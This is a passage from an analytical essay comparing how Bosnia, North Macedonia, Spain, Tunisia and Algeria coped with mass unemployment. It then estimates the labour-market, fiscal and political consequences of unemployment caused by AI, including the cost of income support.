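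Undeclared work is also common in North Macedonia, where it employed 101,022 people in the second quarter of 2026. About half of them worked in farming, forestry or fishing and 17% in construction, according to *North Macedonia Jobless Rate Holds Steady* (Caser, 2026). Many Balkan families own their home and a plot of land, so a few days of building work and a vegetable garden cover more of their needs than they would in a South African township.

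Money from abroad matters at least as much. The war of 1992 to 1995 drove about two million Bosnians from their homes, and more than a million of them left the country. Macedonians had been going to Germany, Switzerland and Australia to work since the 1960s. Later emigrants could therefore stay with relatives while they looked for a job. Leaving also became easier. Macedonians have been able to visit most of the European Union without a visa since 2009 and Bosnians since 2010, and in 2016 Germany opened its labour market to people from the western Balkans who had a job offer. Some Bosnians also have Croatian passports, and some Macedonians have Bulgarian ones, which let them work anywhere in the EU.

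Remittances equal roughly a tenth of Bosnia's GDP. They work much like the support employed South Africans give their relatives, except that the sender earns a German or Austrian wage. They also do not depend on a minister or a local party official. But families with nobody abroad, who are often the poorest, get nothing.

Political parties provided much of the remaining steady income. Bosnia has 14 governments for about 3.4 million people: one for the state, one for each of its halves, ten for the cantons in one half, and one for a self-governing district. Together with state companies, they employ roughly a third of all registered workers. Parties divide up these jobs, and people commonly say that getting one takes a party card or a bribe. In North Macedonia, the opposition published wiretapped conversations in 2015 in which senior officials discussed jobs for supporters of the governing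 party.

One public salary can support a whole household, and everyone in it then has a reason to keep the governing party in office and to stay away from protests. This helps explain why high unemployment did not bring down Balkan governments more often. But people without connections have somebody to blame, and a government that hires for loyalty tends to run schools, hospitals and companies badly.

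### The protests that began in Tuzla

On 5 February 2014 workers from failed detergent, chemical and furniture factories marched on the cantonal government's building in Tuzla, an industrial city in north-eastern Bosnia. The state had sold the factories to private owners who, the workers said, stripped the assets and stopped paying wages and insurance contributions. Some older workers could not retire because years of contributions were missing.

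Jobless young people joined them, and the police used tear gas. Two days later, crowds set fire to government buildings in Tuzla, Sarajevo, Zenica and Mostar. Hundreds of people were hurt, and four cantonal governments resigned. Residents then held open assemblies, called plenums, to draw up demands. In Tuzla they won a cantonal government without party politicians and an end to the salaries officials drew after leaving office.

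The mobilisation account of unrest, in which protest depends on organisation, explains Bosnia's February 2014 protests better than the grievance account does. Registered unemployment reached a record 557,474 the month before the protests, according to Trading Economics, which seems to strongly support the grievance account. But the survey rate had been between about 27% and 28% for several years and stayed there for at least another year. Unlike most of Bosnia's unemployed, the Tuzla workers knew one another, had lost something specific, and could march to the office they held responsible.

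The protests hardly reached Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country. Its leaders called the protests a threat to Republika Srpska. In the general election that October, the Social Democrats lost most of their seats, but the large ethnic parties stayed in power. Many of the young people who had marched later moved to Germany or Austria.

### New jobs or fewer people

Emigration can lower the unemployment rate without creating a single job. Suppose that a labour force of 100 people includes 30 who are unemployed, and ten of those 30 leave the country. The rate falls from 30% to

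20 ÷ 90 = 22%

The result is the same if ten workers leave and ten unemployed people take their jobs.

In Bosnia the employment registers give a rough idea of how much this mattered. The number of registered unemployed fell by 248,000 between January 2014 and July 2026. Over about the same period, the official count of people in work rose from roughly 700,000 to 855,000. Even if every additional job went to somebody on the register, new jobs would account for

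155,000 ÷ 248,000 = 63%

of the fall. The other 37% or more retired, emigrated, or lost their registration because they stopped reporting to the employment office. Figures for a single month are similar: 52% of the 11,147 people struck off in July 2026 had found work.

The unemployment rate can also hide job losses. The number of Bosnians in work fell by 47,000 between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to survey results in two issues of the employment agency's *Monthly report*. The number of unemployed people also fell by 2,000, because about 46,000 more people were outside the labour force. Some of the fall in employment was seasonal, since there is less farming and building work in winter.

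North Macedonia's improvement owes more to new jobs. Its unemployment rate was 36% in 2006, and most of the unemployed had been out of work for a long time. Trading Economics gives a long-term unemployment rate of 31.1% of the labour force for that year and 7.6% for 2025. Comparing the number of workers over time is difficult, because the 2021 census found far fewer residents than the statisticians had assumed. Shares of the adult population are safer:

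| Per 100 adults | 2006 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 35.2 | 46.6 |
| Unemployed | 19.9 | 5.9 |
| Outside the labour force | 44.9 | 47.5 |

The number of unemployed fell by 14 per 100 adults, while the number with jobs rose by 11.4. But emigration can raise the employed share too, by reducing the number of adults. If a tenth of the adults of 2006 had left and none of them had had a job, the employed share would have risen to

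35.2 ÷ 0.9 = 39.1

without any new jobs. That leaves a rise of 7.5 that must have come from new jobs, or a little over half of the fall in unemployment. The true share is probably higher, because many emigrants gave up jobs that other people could take. Foreign companies had opened car parts factories in North Macedonia, attracted by low taxes and subsidies.

So many people have since left North Macedonia that some employers are short of staff. IntelliNews' *Foreign workers fill labour gaps as North Macedonia grapples with unemployment* describes firms hiring people from Nepal and Bangladesh, although registered job-seekers outnumber vacancies by more than ten to one. Many Macedonians will not take jobs at home that pay a fraction of what their relatives earn in Germany.

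### How Spain coped in 2013

Spanish unemployment has averaged 16% since 1976 and peaked at 26.94% in the first quarter of 2013, according to Trading Economics. The rate for people under 25 was above 55%. A housing boom had collapsed after 2007, and construction lost more than half its jobs. Most of Spain's unemployed had therefore worked recently, unlike South Africa's.

Many unemployed Spaniards could claim benefits because they had worked before. Those with enough contributions got unemployment benefit for up to two years, and many who used it up could then claim a means-tested allowance of €426 a month. As people stayed out of work for longer, the official share of job-seekers receiving some benefit fell from about 78% in 2010 to about 62% in 2013.

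Families supported many of the others. About six million people were unemployed, but there were fewer than two million households in which everyone who wanted work was unemployed. Most unemployed people therefore lived with somebody who earned a wage. Young Spaniards already tended to live with their parents until their late twenties, and those who had left often moved back. Grandparents' pensions, which the government did not cut in cash terms, paid many of the bills. Spaniards could work anywhere in the EU, but fairly few left. Most of the people who emigrated were immigrants returning home or moving to another country.

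In Andalusia, in the south, unemployment reached almost 37%, higher than South Africa's rate today. The region has large estates and many landless labourers, who had a long history of strikes and land occupations. In 1984 the government gave farm labourers there and in neighbouring Extremadura a special allowance, which they could claim for about half the year if they had worked a minimum number of days in the fields. In 2013 the government lowered the minimum from the usual 35 days to 20 after a bad olive harvest. The state also paid villages to hire labourers for public works such as paving streets.

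Critics said the scheme bought votes for the Socialists, who governed Andalusia until 2019. But poor labourers would probably have voted for the left anyway, so it is hard to know how many votes the scheme won. Some employers sold false certificates of days worked, and some mayors signed them. The scheme also let people stay in villages that had little work outside the harvest. There was some unrest. In August 2012, for example, members of a labourers' union took trolleys of food from supermarkets without paying. But there was nothing like the riots in South Africa in July 2021.

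### From the squares to parliament

On 15 May 2011 tens of thousands of Spaniards marched against spending cuts, corruption and the two main parties. Some camped in the Puerta del Sol, Madrid's central square, and people in dozens of other cities did the same. Unemployed graduates were prominent among them, but so were students and people with jobs. The camps lasted a few weeks. Many participants then joined neighbourhood assemblies or groups that blocked evictions.

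In January 2014 a group of left-wing academics and activists founded a party, Podemos ("We can"), to turn this anger into votes. It won 8% in the European election four months later and, with its allies, 21% in the general election of December 2015. Ciudadanos, a centrist party from Catalonia, also gained many voters who were tired of corruption. The two old parties' combined share of the vote fell from 73% in 2011 to 51% in 2015. According to El Plural's *Podemos asume su "desaparición como fuerza política electoral"* (2026), Podemos and its allies had more than 70 members of parliament at their peak. In 2020 they joined a government led by the Socialists.

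Podemos did not last as a major party. In the general election of 29 November 2026, it won 0.3% of the vote running on its own, and its only two seats came from places on allied parties' lists (Ríos, 2026, *Irene Montero abandona la política tras quedarse fuera del Congreso*). Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, a Socialist, conceded defeat that evening. The conservative People's Party won 134 of the 350 seats and the far-right party Vox won 52. Together, the two parties have a majority that neither has alone (Veitía, 2026, *Spain's PP won fewer seats than in 2023 and now needs Vox*).

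Vox did badly when unemployment was high. In 2015 and 2016, when about a fifth of the labour force was out of work, it won 0.2% of the vote. It first entered the national parliament in 2019, when unemployment was about 14%, and won 16% of the vote in 2026, when unemployment was about 10%. Its campaign promises included tougher immigration controls and preferential access to some public services for Spaniards (Xinhua, *Spain's right-wing parties secure majority of lower house seats*, 2026). Resentment over jobs may still have helped Vox, since foreign workers accounted for all the employment growth in the third quarter of 2026 (Dávila, *Spain’s job growth slows in summer as unemployment rate rises*, 2026).

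Greece had similar unemployment to Spain, about 27% in 2013, but much weaker protection. Unemployment benefit lasted a year at most, and the state was cutting wages and pensions as its emergency loans required. The party system also changed faster than Spain's. The Socialists fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to 5% in January 2015, when the left-wing party Syriza took power. Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party whose members attacked migrants and opponents, won about 7% in 2012. In 2020 a court convicted its leaders of running a criminal organisation. Greece had more political violence than Spain, but both countries kept their constitutions and changed governments through elections.

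### Tunisia's jobless graduates

In the years before Tunisia's revolution, unemployment rose sharply among university graduates but not overall. The graduate rate rose from about 14% in 2005 to 23% in 2010. The overall rate was 12.4% in late 2007, its lowest since at least 2005, according to Trading Economics, and about 13% in 2010.

The state had expanded the universities quickly, and for decades a degree had led to a government job. Then the government slowed its hiring, while private firms mostly offered low-paid work in textiles, tourism and call centres. Afrobarometer's *Tunisian youth see their country as moving in the wrong direction* also lists low investment, corruption, cronyism and neglect of the interior among the barriers young people faced. This fits relative deprivation theory, since graduates had good reason to expect a secure job.

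The first big revolt came in the phosphate-mining region of Gafsa, in the south-west. The state mining company had cut its workforce from about 14,000 in the 1980s to about 5,000. In January 2008 it published the results of a recruitment competition in the town of Redeyef. Residents said the jobs had gone to relatives and allies of local union bosses and ruling party officials. Unemployed graduates, miners' widows and families occupied offices and blocked the phosphate railway, and local teachers in the trade union federation helped organise them. The protests lasted about six months, until the police shot a man dead and the courts jailed the leaders.

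The government kept the revolt inside the region by surrounding the towns and censoring the news. It failed to contain the revolt that began three years later, on 17 December 2010, when Mohamed Bouazizi, a street trader in the poor interior town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after an official confiscated his goods. Bouazizi was an informal worker with a large family to support and had not finished secondary school, though news reports often called him a jobless graduate.

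Lawyers, teachers and unemployed graduates in the region organised the first marches, and videos spread online. After police killed protesters in other interior towns, union branches called strikes in the big coastal cities. By the time President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011, just over 300 people had died. Jobless graduates helped start the revolution, but they could hardly have won without unions whose members had jobs.

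### A democracy that did not bring jobs

Unemployment in Tunisia rose to 18.9% by the end of 2011, as tourists and investors stayed away, and about a third of graduates in the labour force had no work. Tunisians wrote a new constitution in 2014 and held free elections, but unemployment stayed at around 15% or higher.

Unemployed Tunisians used their new freedom to demand work from the state. In Gafsa, job seekers repeatedly blocked the mines and the railway, and phosphate output fell from about eight million tonnes in 2010 to less than half that in most later years. The government responded by hiring thousands of people into the mining company and into "environmental" companies that paid them but gave them little to do. The public wage bill grew much faster than the economy, which left less for roads, hospitals and anything that might have created other jobs. In 2020 parliament passed a law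 promising public jobs to graduates who had been unemployed for more than ten years.

Many voters lost patience with the parties. In 2019 they elected Kais Saied, a law lecturer without a party, as president, and young people supported him by an especially large margin. In July 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19, he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. Crowds celebrated in the streets. He then wrote a constitution that gave the president far more power. He won re-election in 2024 after the authorities had jailed or excluded most of his serious rivals.

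Unemployment probably made Tunisians more willing to give up their democracy, but it was not the only reason. Terrorist attacks damaged tourism in 2015, governments changed about once a year, and parliament was deadlocked. The president, not the unemployed, suspended parliament. Similarly, most unemployed people in Weimar Germany did not vote for the party that ended democracy there.

Saied has not solved the problem either. He refused to apply the law for long-term unemployed graduates. Financial Afrik reported that graduate unemployment was 24.2% in the first quarter of 2026, with rates of 14.2% for men and 32% for women. Many young Tunisians have tried to leave, but few can get a European visa, and the EU has paid Tunisia to stop migrant boats.

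### Oil money in Algeria

Algeria tried to buy peace more openly than the other four countries. Oil and gas provided more than 90% of its export earnings and most of the government's revenue. It had also already been through a civil war. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and young people rioted in 1988. The government then allowed other parties to compete, but the army cancelled the 1991–92 election when an Islamist party was about to win it. The war that followed killed more than 100,000 people. Unemployed young men were among the Islamists' supporters, but the war began only after the army had stopped the Islamists from taking power legally.

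In January 2011 riots broke out in many Algerian cities over the price of sugar and cooking oil. With oil at around $100 a barrel, the government could afford a quick response. It cut taxes and import duties on both foods, gave public employees large pay rises, some backdated by years, and created temporary jobs for graduates. It also eased the terms of start-up loans for unemployed young people, who now had to provide only 1% or 2% of the money themselves. Many bought vans or taxis, and many never repaid the loans. Public spending rose by about a quarter that year.

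The president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, stayed in power, though it is hard to say how much the money helped, because thousands of police also blocked marches in the capital and many Algerians feared another civil war. Protests continued on a smaller scale. In 2013 thousands of people gathered in Ouargla, a desert town near the main oil fields, because the oil companies were hiring few locals. As in Gafsa, people could see the wealth leaving their region.

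Oil prices fell by more than half after mid-2014. Algeria spent more than half of its foreign reserves over the next few years, stopped most public hiring and raised fuel prices. In February 2019 Bouteflika, who was 81 and had rarely spoken in public since a stroke in 2013, announced that he would seek a fifth term. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against him, and they came back every Friday. The marches were almost entirely peaceful. In April the army withdrew its support and he resigned.

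Moeletsi Mbeki's forecast for South Africa, that people would revolt when the state could no longer afford to keep them quiet, only partly fits Algeria. The Algerian state had less to spend before the protests began, but in 2019 it was still subsidising bread, milk, fuel and housing, and unemployment was only slightly higher than in 2010. The marchers mainly demanded that the whole ruling group should go. Pay rises and loans can settle complaints about prices or wages, but they don't remove the humiliation people feel at having an absent president.

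The protesters did not get the change of system they wanted. A former prime minister became president in an election that most voters ignored, and the pandemic ended the marches in 2020. The police then arrested many activists. In 2022, with oil prices high again, the government introduced a monthly allowance for first-time job-seekers aged 19 to 40, which soon had about two million recipients.

### Four conditions

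The table compares the five countries, around the time of their main crisis, on four factors that could make mass unemployment easier or harder to live with. South Africa is in the last row.

| Country | Could people leave? | Did most have a reliable income? | Could voters remove the government? | Did an educated group lack the jobs it expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 2014 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
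| North Macedonia, 2000s | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Spain, 2013 | Yes, but few did | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tunisia, 2010 | Only some | No | No | Yes |
| Algeria, 2019 | Only some | Partly | No | Yes |
| South Africa, 2024 | Only some | Partly | Yes | Mostly not |

The cases differ most clearly in whether voters could remove their leaders. Crowds forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Algeria, whom voters could not remove, while angry Spaniards founded parties and changed their government at elections. This agrees with the contrast between Eswatini and its neighbours. But elections did not prevent the fires in Bosnia, where power-sharing rules make it hard to vote the ethnic parties out. Each party usually competes only for its own group's votes and then has to be included in government. Tunisia's democracy also failed in 2021 despite free elections.

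When educated people can't find the jobs they expected, protest seems to become more likely and better organised. Spain had such a group too, but its constitution was never in danger. Tunisian graduates are more likely to be unemployed than other Tunisians, whereas the unemployment rate for South African graduates is about a third of the national rate. The South Africans who could lead a national movement of the unemployed therefore mostly have work. If graduate unemployment in South Africa rose to Tunisian levels, the country's past stability would be weaker evidence that it will remain stable.

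Emigration probably did the most for stability in Bosnia and North Macedonia, because discontented people left and sent money to those who stayed. But it may also help bad governments last longer. Bosnia's parties lose many of their likeliest critics and keep the voters who depend on them for jobs. South Africans cannot rely on emigration to the same extent. Skilled workers leave, but no rich neighbouring country offers jobs to millions of people who have never worked.

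The effect of income protection is harder to judge because Spain, which had the best protection and the least violence, was also the richest of the five and had a capable police force and courts. In Algeria, public money seems to have helped stability for several years without making the government legitimate.

### The limits of five chosen cases

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

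ways, and five countries can cover at most five of them. Tunisia and Algeria both lacked a vote that could remove the president, and both also had many frustrated graduates and limited legal ways to emigrate. The comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. The answers in the table are also matters of judgement, and it is easy to judge that an income was unreliable or a vote meaningless when one already knows that a revolution followed.

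Choosing cases by hand makes this worse, because people study Tunisia for its revolution and Spain for getting through a famous crisis. Morocco could just as well have been included. Its unemployed graduates have protested outside parliament in Rabat since the 1990s, its voters cannot remove the king, and many of its people work informally. Tunisia's conditions were similar, but Morocco's king kept his throne in 2011 after offering a new constitution and an early election. With Morocco in place of Tunisia, the same comparison would suggest that jobless graduates are not very dangerous to an undemocratic ruler.

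The five cases were not independent of one another either. Algeria's government raised public pay just after Algerians had watched Ben Ali fall, and the Spaniards who camped in the Puerta del Sol took the idea partly from Cairo's Tahrir Square, where Egyptians had followed the Tunisian example. Some of what looks like the effect of domestic conditions may have been imitation. A fairer test would take every country whose unemployment stayed above a fixed level for ten years and record the four conditions in each before checking which countries had revolts.

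## How far the record applies to unemployment caused by AI

Bosnia, Tunisia and South Africa had mass unemployment because their economies offered too few jobs. AI could cause it even in a fast-growing economy, by doing people's work more cheaply than they can. To test how much of the South African record would apply, suppose unemployment in a rich country rises from 5% to 30% within ten years and stays there. Office workers lose their jobs first, and total output either stays flat or grows by half.

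Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reported that the United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026, or 4.0% of the labour force. The labour force is therefore about

6.9 ÷ 0.04 = 172.5 million

and a rise of 25 percentage points would put another 43 million people out of work. The main white-collar sectors account for 20% of American employment, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), or roughly 32 million jobs. Even if AI eliminated all of them, many shop workers, drivers and others would have to lose their jobs too before unemployment reached 30%.

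### What the labour data show so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment yet. The American unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. But the workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed, so the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. Bosnia's rate also fell partly because fewer people were looking for work.

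The clearest warning sign is weak hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) described research that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers said that companies were mostly failing to hire people rather than laying them off. They noted that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could explain part of the gap. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be only about 3% of the 43 million jobs in the scenario.

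Studies of young workers disagree. One found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. Danish researchers found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that used AI more. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that the deterioration began before AI was widely used. EPI's *Class of 2026* found job growth in occupations that young graduates tend to enter. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market.

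The South African bank Capitec plans to grow without employing more people. Its chief executive, Graham Lee, told TechCentral that AI was making staff more productive and that the bank did not intend to cut jobs. South African law requires employers to consult workers before laying them off, but not before leaving a vacancy unfilled. A country could therefore lose many jobs to AI without any mass layoffs for people to protest against.

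### What economists expect

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three possible paths for the United States but does not give the likelihood of each. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the results for 2030.

| Scenario | Share of tasks that use AI | Extra GDP | Unemployment rate |
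|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% | Almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% | Nearly 12% |

Even in the extreme scenario, unemployment stays well below South Africa's rate, although it reaches about 18% among people who start in office and other cognitive jobs.

Economists outside the AI companies mostly expect smaller effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from 69 economists, as well as from AI experts, forecasters with accurate records and members of the public. On average, the economists put the chance that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 at 14%. If it did, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attributed roughly half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.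 The survey ended in February 2026, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the economists might now think rapid progress more likely. But they disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports an expected unemployment rate of only 6% in the same rapid scenario. These forecasts are compatible because people who stop looking for work leave the labour force and are not counted as unemployed. A rich country could lose millions of jobs to AI while its official unemployment rate stayed low. The broad rate, which also counts people who have given up looking, would be a better guide, as it is in South Africa.

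At the other end of the range, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

### People who lose careers and people who never start one

Most unemployed South Africans have never worked or last worked more than five years ago. An accountant who loses her job to AI, by contrast, would lose an income, a profession and the future she had planned, and she could compare her life with last year's. Such a recent loss makes protest more likely, at least at first. The factory workers who started Bosnia's protests in 2014 had lost specific jobs and knew whom to blame, unlike most of the country's unemployed. But the villagers of Marienthal mostly withdrew from politics after they lost their jobs.

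If companies stop hiring instead of laying people off, the difference from South Africa is smaller. The accountant keeps her job until she retires, but her daughter, who has just qualified, never gets one. The daughter has no former colleagues to organise with, but she has a degree and expected a career. She would most resemble Tunisia's jobless graduates, whose numbers grew in the years before the 2011 revolution.

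Educated people are also better at organising. In South Africa, people who had finished secondary school were more likely to join a peaceful protest, but not a violent one. In Spain, academics and activists drew on the anger behind the 2011 protests to found a party that later joined the government. Mass unemployment among graduates would therefore probably produce more protest than South Africa has seen from its unemployed, and more of that protest would be national. The evidence that it would produce more violence is weaker, since Morocco's jobless graduates have protested for decades without overthrowing the king.

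Most American office workers have no union, however. A strike would also achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work.

### Faster job loss in a richer economy

South African families have had decades to adapt to unemployment by moving in with pensioners and sharing wages. A rich country in which unemployment rose to 30% in ten years would have less time, and many of its people live alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could eliminate jobs faster than workers can retrain, and that existing safety nets cannot cope with losses in many industries at once. The paper presents this as a warning and does not test it. The long delays in paying the first SRD grants in 2020 support the claim about safety nets.

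A rapid rise in unemployment probably makes unrest more likely, but constitutional government can survive it. Spain's unemployment rate rose from 8% to 27% in about six years, and the country still changed its government through elections. Many unemployed Spaniards received benefits, though, and could hope that their old jobs would return when the economy recovered. People who lost their jobs to AI would have less reason to expect that.

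South Africa's economy has barely grown for years, whereas an economy with powerful AI might grow quickly. Growth makes unrest less likely if the state shares the proceeds, because the state can then support the jobless without cutting anyone else's income. The research on Latin America supports this, since welfare spending reduced conflict more where inequality also fell. But growth can also make exclusion harder to bear. Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in which drivers become furious when only the other lane keeps moving. Tunisia's economy grew steadily in the decade before its revolution.

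### Who owns the income from AI

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, capital income is 81.4% higher than it would have been without AI, according to The State of AI. If capital's share of income was 40% to begin with, the increase equals

0.40 × 81.4% = 33% of the original GDP

which is about as large as the whole 32% rise in output. Workers as a group would gain almost nothing.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why this could happen. In their model,

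output = F(K, G(H, AI))

where K is physical capital, including computer chips and robots, and H is human cognitive work. The function G combines human and AI work into the total amount of thinking available, and F combines that thinking with machines. If some essential tasks still need people, human work stays scarce and well paid. If AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes abundant and the supply of chips and robots limits output. The share of income that goes to physical capital then approaches 100%, while the shares for human work and for AI software approach zero.

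Whether unemployment caused by AI makes unrest more likely depends on where the owners of the AI companies are and whether the state can tax them. The United States and China have most of the leading AI companies. South Africa would mostly be a customer, so it could lose office jobs while the profits went abroad. Most people in poorer countries would then face unemployment as high as South Africa's, without the economic growth that AI would bring to the United States. There is no direct evidence on unrest in such a case. The nearest comparisons are Gafsa in Tunisia and Ouargla in Algeria, where residents protested because the wealth from local mines and oil fields brought them few jobs.

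### Would middle-class job loss get more attention?

Belling (2026) argues in *AI is bringing unemployment to the middle class* that governments will treat AI job losses as an emergency because they affect the middle class. Ayal Belling helped found Organising for Work, a South African movement of unemployed people. He thinks South Africa never treated working-class joblessness as urgent and that the loss of office jobs will change this.

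He made five predictions for February 2027:

- Employment figures will show an accelerating fall in office jobs.
- These losses will be at the top of the president's annual address.
- The Treasury will respond with money.
- The Reserve Bank will start to consider unemployment when it sets interest rates.
- South Africans will begin to feel that they are all in this together.

The best evidence for his view is the SRD grant. The cabinet had rejected a basic income in 2002, when unemployment was around 30%, but it created a grant for jobless adults within weeks of a lockdown that stopped almost everyone's work.

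But a government can also help the middle class without helping everyone else. In the first half of the twentieth century, the South African state gave poor white men jobs on the railways and did nothing similar for Black workers. In 2020 Tunisia's parliament promised public jobs only to long-term unemployed graduates. Well-off South Africans responded to crime partly by hiring guards, which did little for people in the townships. A threatened middle class might likewise demand longer unemployment insurance for people with a work record, which would exclude most of South Africa's unemployed.

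The losses may also be too gradual to alarm anyone. Graduate unemployment in South Africa rose from 6.6% in 2020 to 10.3% at the end of 2025, yet by Belling's own account the president did not mention the threat to office jobs in his February 2026 address. Belling has a political interest in the argument, since he works for a new party that wants to guarantee public work to every unemployed person. His first four predictions are specific enough to check within months.

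### The cost of supporting 30% unemployed

As with South Africa's grants, the cost as a share of GDP is the share of adults paid times the payment as a share of GDP per adult. If 62% of adults are in the labour force, as in the United States, and 30% of those are unemployed, then

0.62 × 0.30 = 18.6% of adults

need support, up from 3.1% when unemployment is 5%. The table prices two payments. If GDP per adult starts at $100,000, the lower payment is $20,000 a year and the higher one $50,000.

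| Payment to each unemployed person | 5% unemployed | 30% unemployed, output flat | 30% unemployed, output up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original GDP per adult | 0.6% of GDP | 3.7% of GDP | 2.5% of GDP |
| 50% of the original GDP per adult | 1.6% of GDP | 9.3% of GDP | 6.2% of GDP |

The lower payment would cost about the same share of GDP as all of South Africa's social grants. The last column assumes that the payment does not rise as the economy grows. If it rose at the same rate as the economy, it would cost the same share of GDP as with flat output.

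Job losses also reduce tax revenue. Suppose that wages are 60% of GDP, and that the state collects 30% of wages and 15% of other income. As unemployment rises from 5% to 30%, the number of workers falls from 95 to 70 per 100 people in the labour force. If pay per worker stays the same, total wages fall from 60% of the original GDP to

60 × (70 ÷ 95) = 44%

and the owners of capital receive the rest of the income. The next table shows the effect on the budget.

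| Percentage of the original GDP | Output flat | Output up by half |
|---|---|---|
| Change in tax revenue | −2.4 | +5.1 |
| Extra cost of the lower payment | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Extra cost of the higher payment | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Budget balance with the lower payment | −5.5 | +2.0 |
| Budget balance with the higher payment | −10.1 | −2.6 |

If output grows by half, the state can afford the lower payment without raising any tax rate, but if output stays flat, the state needs new revenue even for the lower payment. Both results assume that the state collects 15% of capital income, which is harder than taxing wages because companies can move profits abroad. They also assume that other public spending does not grow and that people who have stopped looking for work do not get the payment.

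A basic income for every adult would cost much more, at 20% or 50% of GDP if output stayed flat and 13% or 33% if it grew by half. The state could take some of that back from people who still had good incomes.

### Would the state still need its citizens?

A state that can afford to support the jobless may still choose not to. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government funded by oil depends little on taxing its citizens' work, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Drago and Laine argue that income from AI would weaken the incentives of governments and companies in the same way.

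In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper from the same year, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that states have served people's interests partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles one by one, citizens could lose their influence without a coup or an AI rebellion.

Citizens whose labour was no longer needed would still have votes and courts, and South Africa provides some evidence that these could protect them. About a quarter or more of its workforce has been unemployed for most of three decades, and unemployed people pay little income tax. The state nevertheless extended child support to millions of families and created the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant. Campaigners have also used the constitutional right to social assistance to win a court order that would make the grant easier to get.

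But the same record shows how little a state may give people whose work it does not need. Healthy adults got nothing until 2020, and the SRD grant is worth less than half of the food poverty line. The government also appealed against the court order. Voting protects only people who vote, and turnout among eligible adults had fallen to 41% by 2024.

South Africa's government also depends on people in ways that an AI-funded state might not. Workers and employers provide much of its tax revenue, and its police and soldiers are human. Algeria's president resigned in 2019 after the army withdrew its support, but a ruler with automated weapons and surveillance would need fewer people to cooperate. Norway's experience suggests that a state with strong courts and elections can become rich from oil without neglecting its citizens. However, Norway had those institutions before it found oil, and it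 still needs its citizens to work.

In an established democracy, the loss of economic leverage would therefore probably show first in benefit levels and eligibility rules, not in cancelled elections. Citizens might do better to secure legal rights to an income while employers and governments still need their work.

### Wellbeing without a job

Even a generous payment may not replace what people get from work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, reviews studies of several groups who live without ordinary jobs. It finds that involuntary job loss harms life satisfaction and mental health more than the lost income can explain, and that the harm grows with time. People's day-to-day mood often changes much less.

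Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. People who chose to retire are generally content. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even though their income and daily routine stay the same. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what society expects of a working-age adult.

If that is right, unemployment might hurt less once it became normal, but the evidence from South Africa is discouraging. Most working-age adults there have no job, yet the young men in Dawson and Fouksman's fieldwork still condemned laziness. Chan and colleagues also expect norms against laziness to persist for some time, especially if only some people lose their jobs. They conclude that a basic income would help but be far from enough.

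Low wellbeing does not necessarily lead to unrest, and in Marienthal it came with apathy. The study of husbands in Bangalore suggests that domestic violence is a more likely result.

### Cash, shares, public jobs or shorter hours

Economists and the public want different responses to AI job losses. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% of economists supported retraining, 37% a basic income and 14% a public job guarantee. Among the public, 48% supported a basic income and 57% the job guarantee. The economists expected retraining to bring about 2.8 million more Americans into the labour force if AI advanced rapidly. That would help if AI destroyed a few million jobs, but not much if it destroyed 43 million. Relying on education alone is also risky, since in South Africa people who finish secondary school are almost as likely to be unemployed as those who drop out.

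Cash has the best record in South Africa. Grants reduced hunger, and SRD recipients looked for work more. The worst failures came from trying to pay only those who qualified, because checks of applicants' bank accounts appear to have rejected many of them. A basic income would avoid those checks, but governments can let a cash payment lose value, as South Africa has done with the SRD grant. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying the payment to total capital income, and expect the owners of capital to lobby against that.

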